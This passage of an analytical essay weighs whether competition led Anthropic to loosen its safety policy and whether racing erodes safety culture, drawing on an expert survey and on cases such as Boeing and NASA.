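| The company fixed a flawed policy | People inside the company point out the flaws well before the change, and useful safeguards survive | Karnofsky argued for the change for about a year. Existing safeguards stayed, and regular risk reports were new |
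| The company would never have paused | The wording changes, but decisions about releases don't | The escape clause already allowed it to continue. Later decisions would be a better test |

These explanations overlap, because Karnofsky's objection to a long pause depends partly on competition. He says slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry would reliably do the same. Anthropic and its critics therefore largely agree that rivals influenced the decision, but they disagree about whether it was a sensible response or a failure of resolve.

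Anthropic's own statements are weaker evidence than they look, because competition is also a convenient excuse. Suppose Anthropic would mention rivals with probability 0.9 if competition were decisive and 0.5 if it weren't. Starting from even odds, its statements would raise the probability that competition was decisive to only 0.64.

An appendix to the new policy is more informative because it states how Anthropic intends to act at different levels of competition. If Anthropic is developing a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it doesn't yet match them. This is direct evidence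 that competition affects how much delay Anthropic will accept for safety, although it only shows the company's intentions.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a test that covers more than one decision. Revisions to a company's policy should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, whereas if its standards are drifting, the revisions should follow competitive events and make the wording more permissive. The record so far is mixed. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025, it added new capability thresholds. The exceptions for competition loosened more steadily. Williams and Freund report that the 2023 version of the policy allowed looser safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", while the October 2024 version allowed them if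 a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections.

Timing may not settle the question even with more revisions. Anthropic had published three more versions by the end of May 2026, but AI companies release models so often that nearly any revision will come soon after a rival's launch. A memo linking a specific change to a specific launch would be much stronger evidence.

Even if competition caused the decision, a change in written policy doesn't show that Anthropic's safety culture weakened. Karnofsky argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Evidence about culture would have to come from what staff did afterwards, such as whether they still delayed releases over safety concerns.

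The case could eventually provide evidence for the return arrow too. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Companies seem to copy each other, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. But government pressure could have led them to adopt the frameworks anyway, and publishing a framework isn't the same as delaying a release. To support the arrow, a rival's records would have to show that it launched earlier because Anthropic had become less likely to pause.

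### What experts believe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 specialists, many of whom take racing seriously. They rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are, and about 7 percent if they take pragmatic precautions. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

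These figures aren't independent evidence for the arrow from racing to safety culture. The definition the experts read already stated that competition increases the risk of developers releasing unsafe systems, so they were judging how bad that would be, not whether it was true. The definition didn't mention any effect of safety culture on racing. The study describes its probabilities as summaries of expert belief.

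### The evidence for each arrow

The table splits each arrow in two, because the evidence for one part is often much better than for the other.

| Arrow | Evidence | Rival explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing → less care in particular decisions | Boeing's response to Airbus; Anthropic's promise to delay only under certain competitive conditions; players' responses to unsafe rivals | Boeing also wanted to save money; Anthropic was fixing a flawed policy; some pairs of players were simply less careful | Fairly high |
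| Racing → weaker safety culture | Standards that slipped over years at Boeing and, under schedule pressure, at NASA | Budgets, schedules and past success can weaken a culture without a rival, and researchers chose cases that ended in disaster | Moderate |
| Weak safety culture → earlier releases | NASA's launch approvals, which became easier as standards slipped | Pressure to keep to the schedule both weakened standards and brought approvals forward | Moderate |
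| Earlier releases caused by weak safety culture → more racing by rivals | Players' responses to unsafe rivals, in a game where unsafe development was always faster | Rivals respond to any strong product, whether or not its maker was careless | Low |
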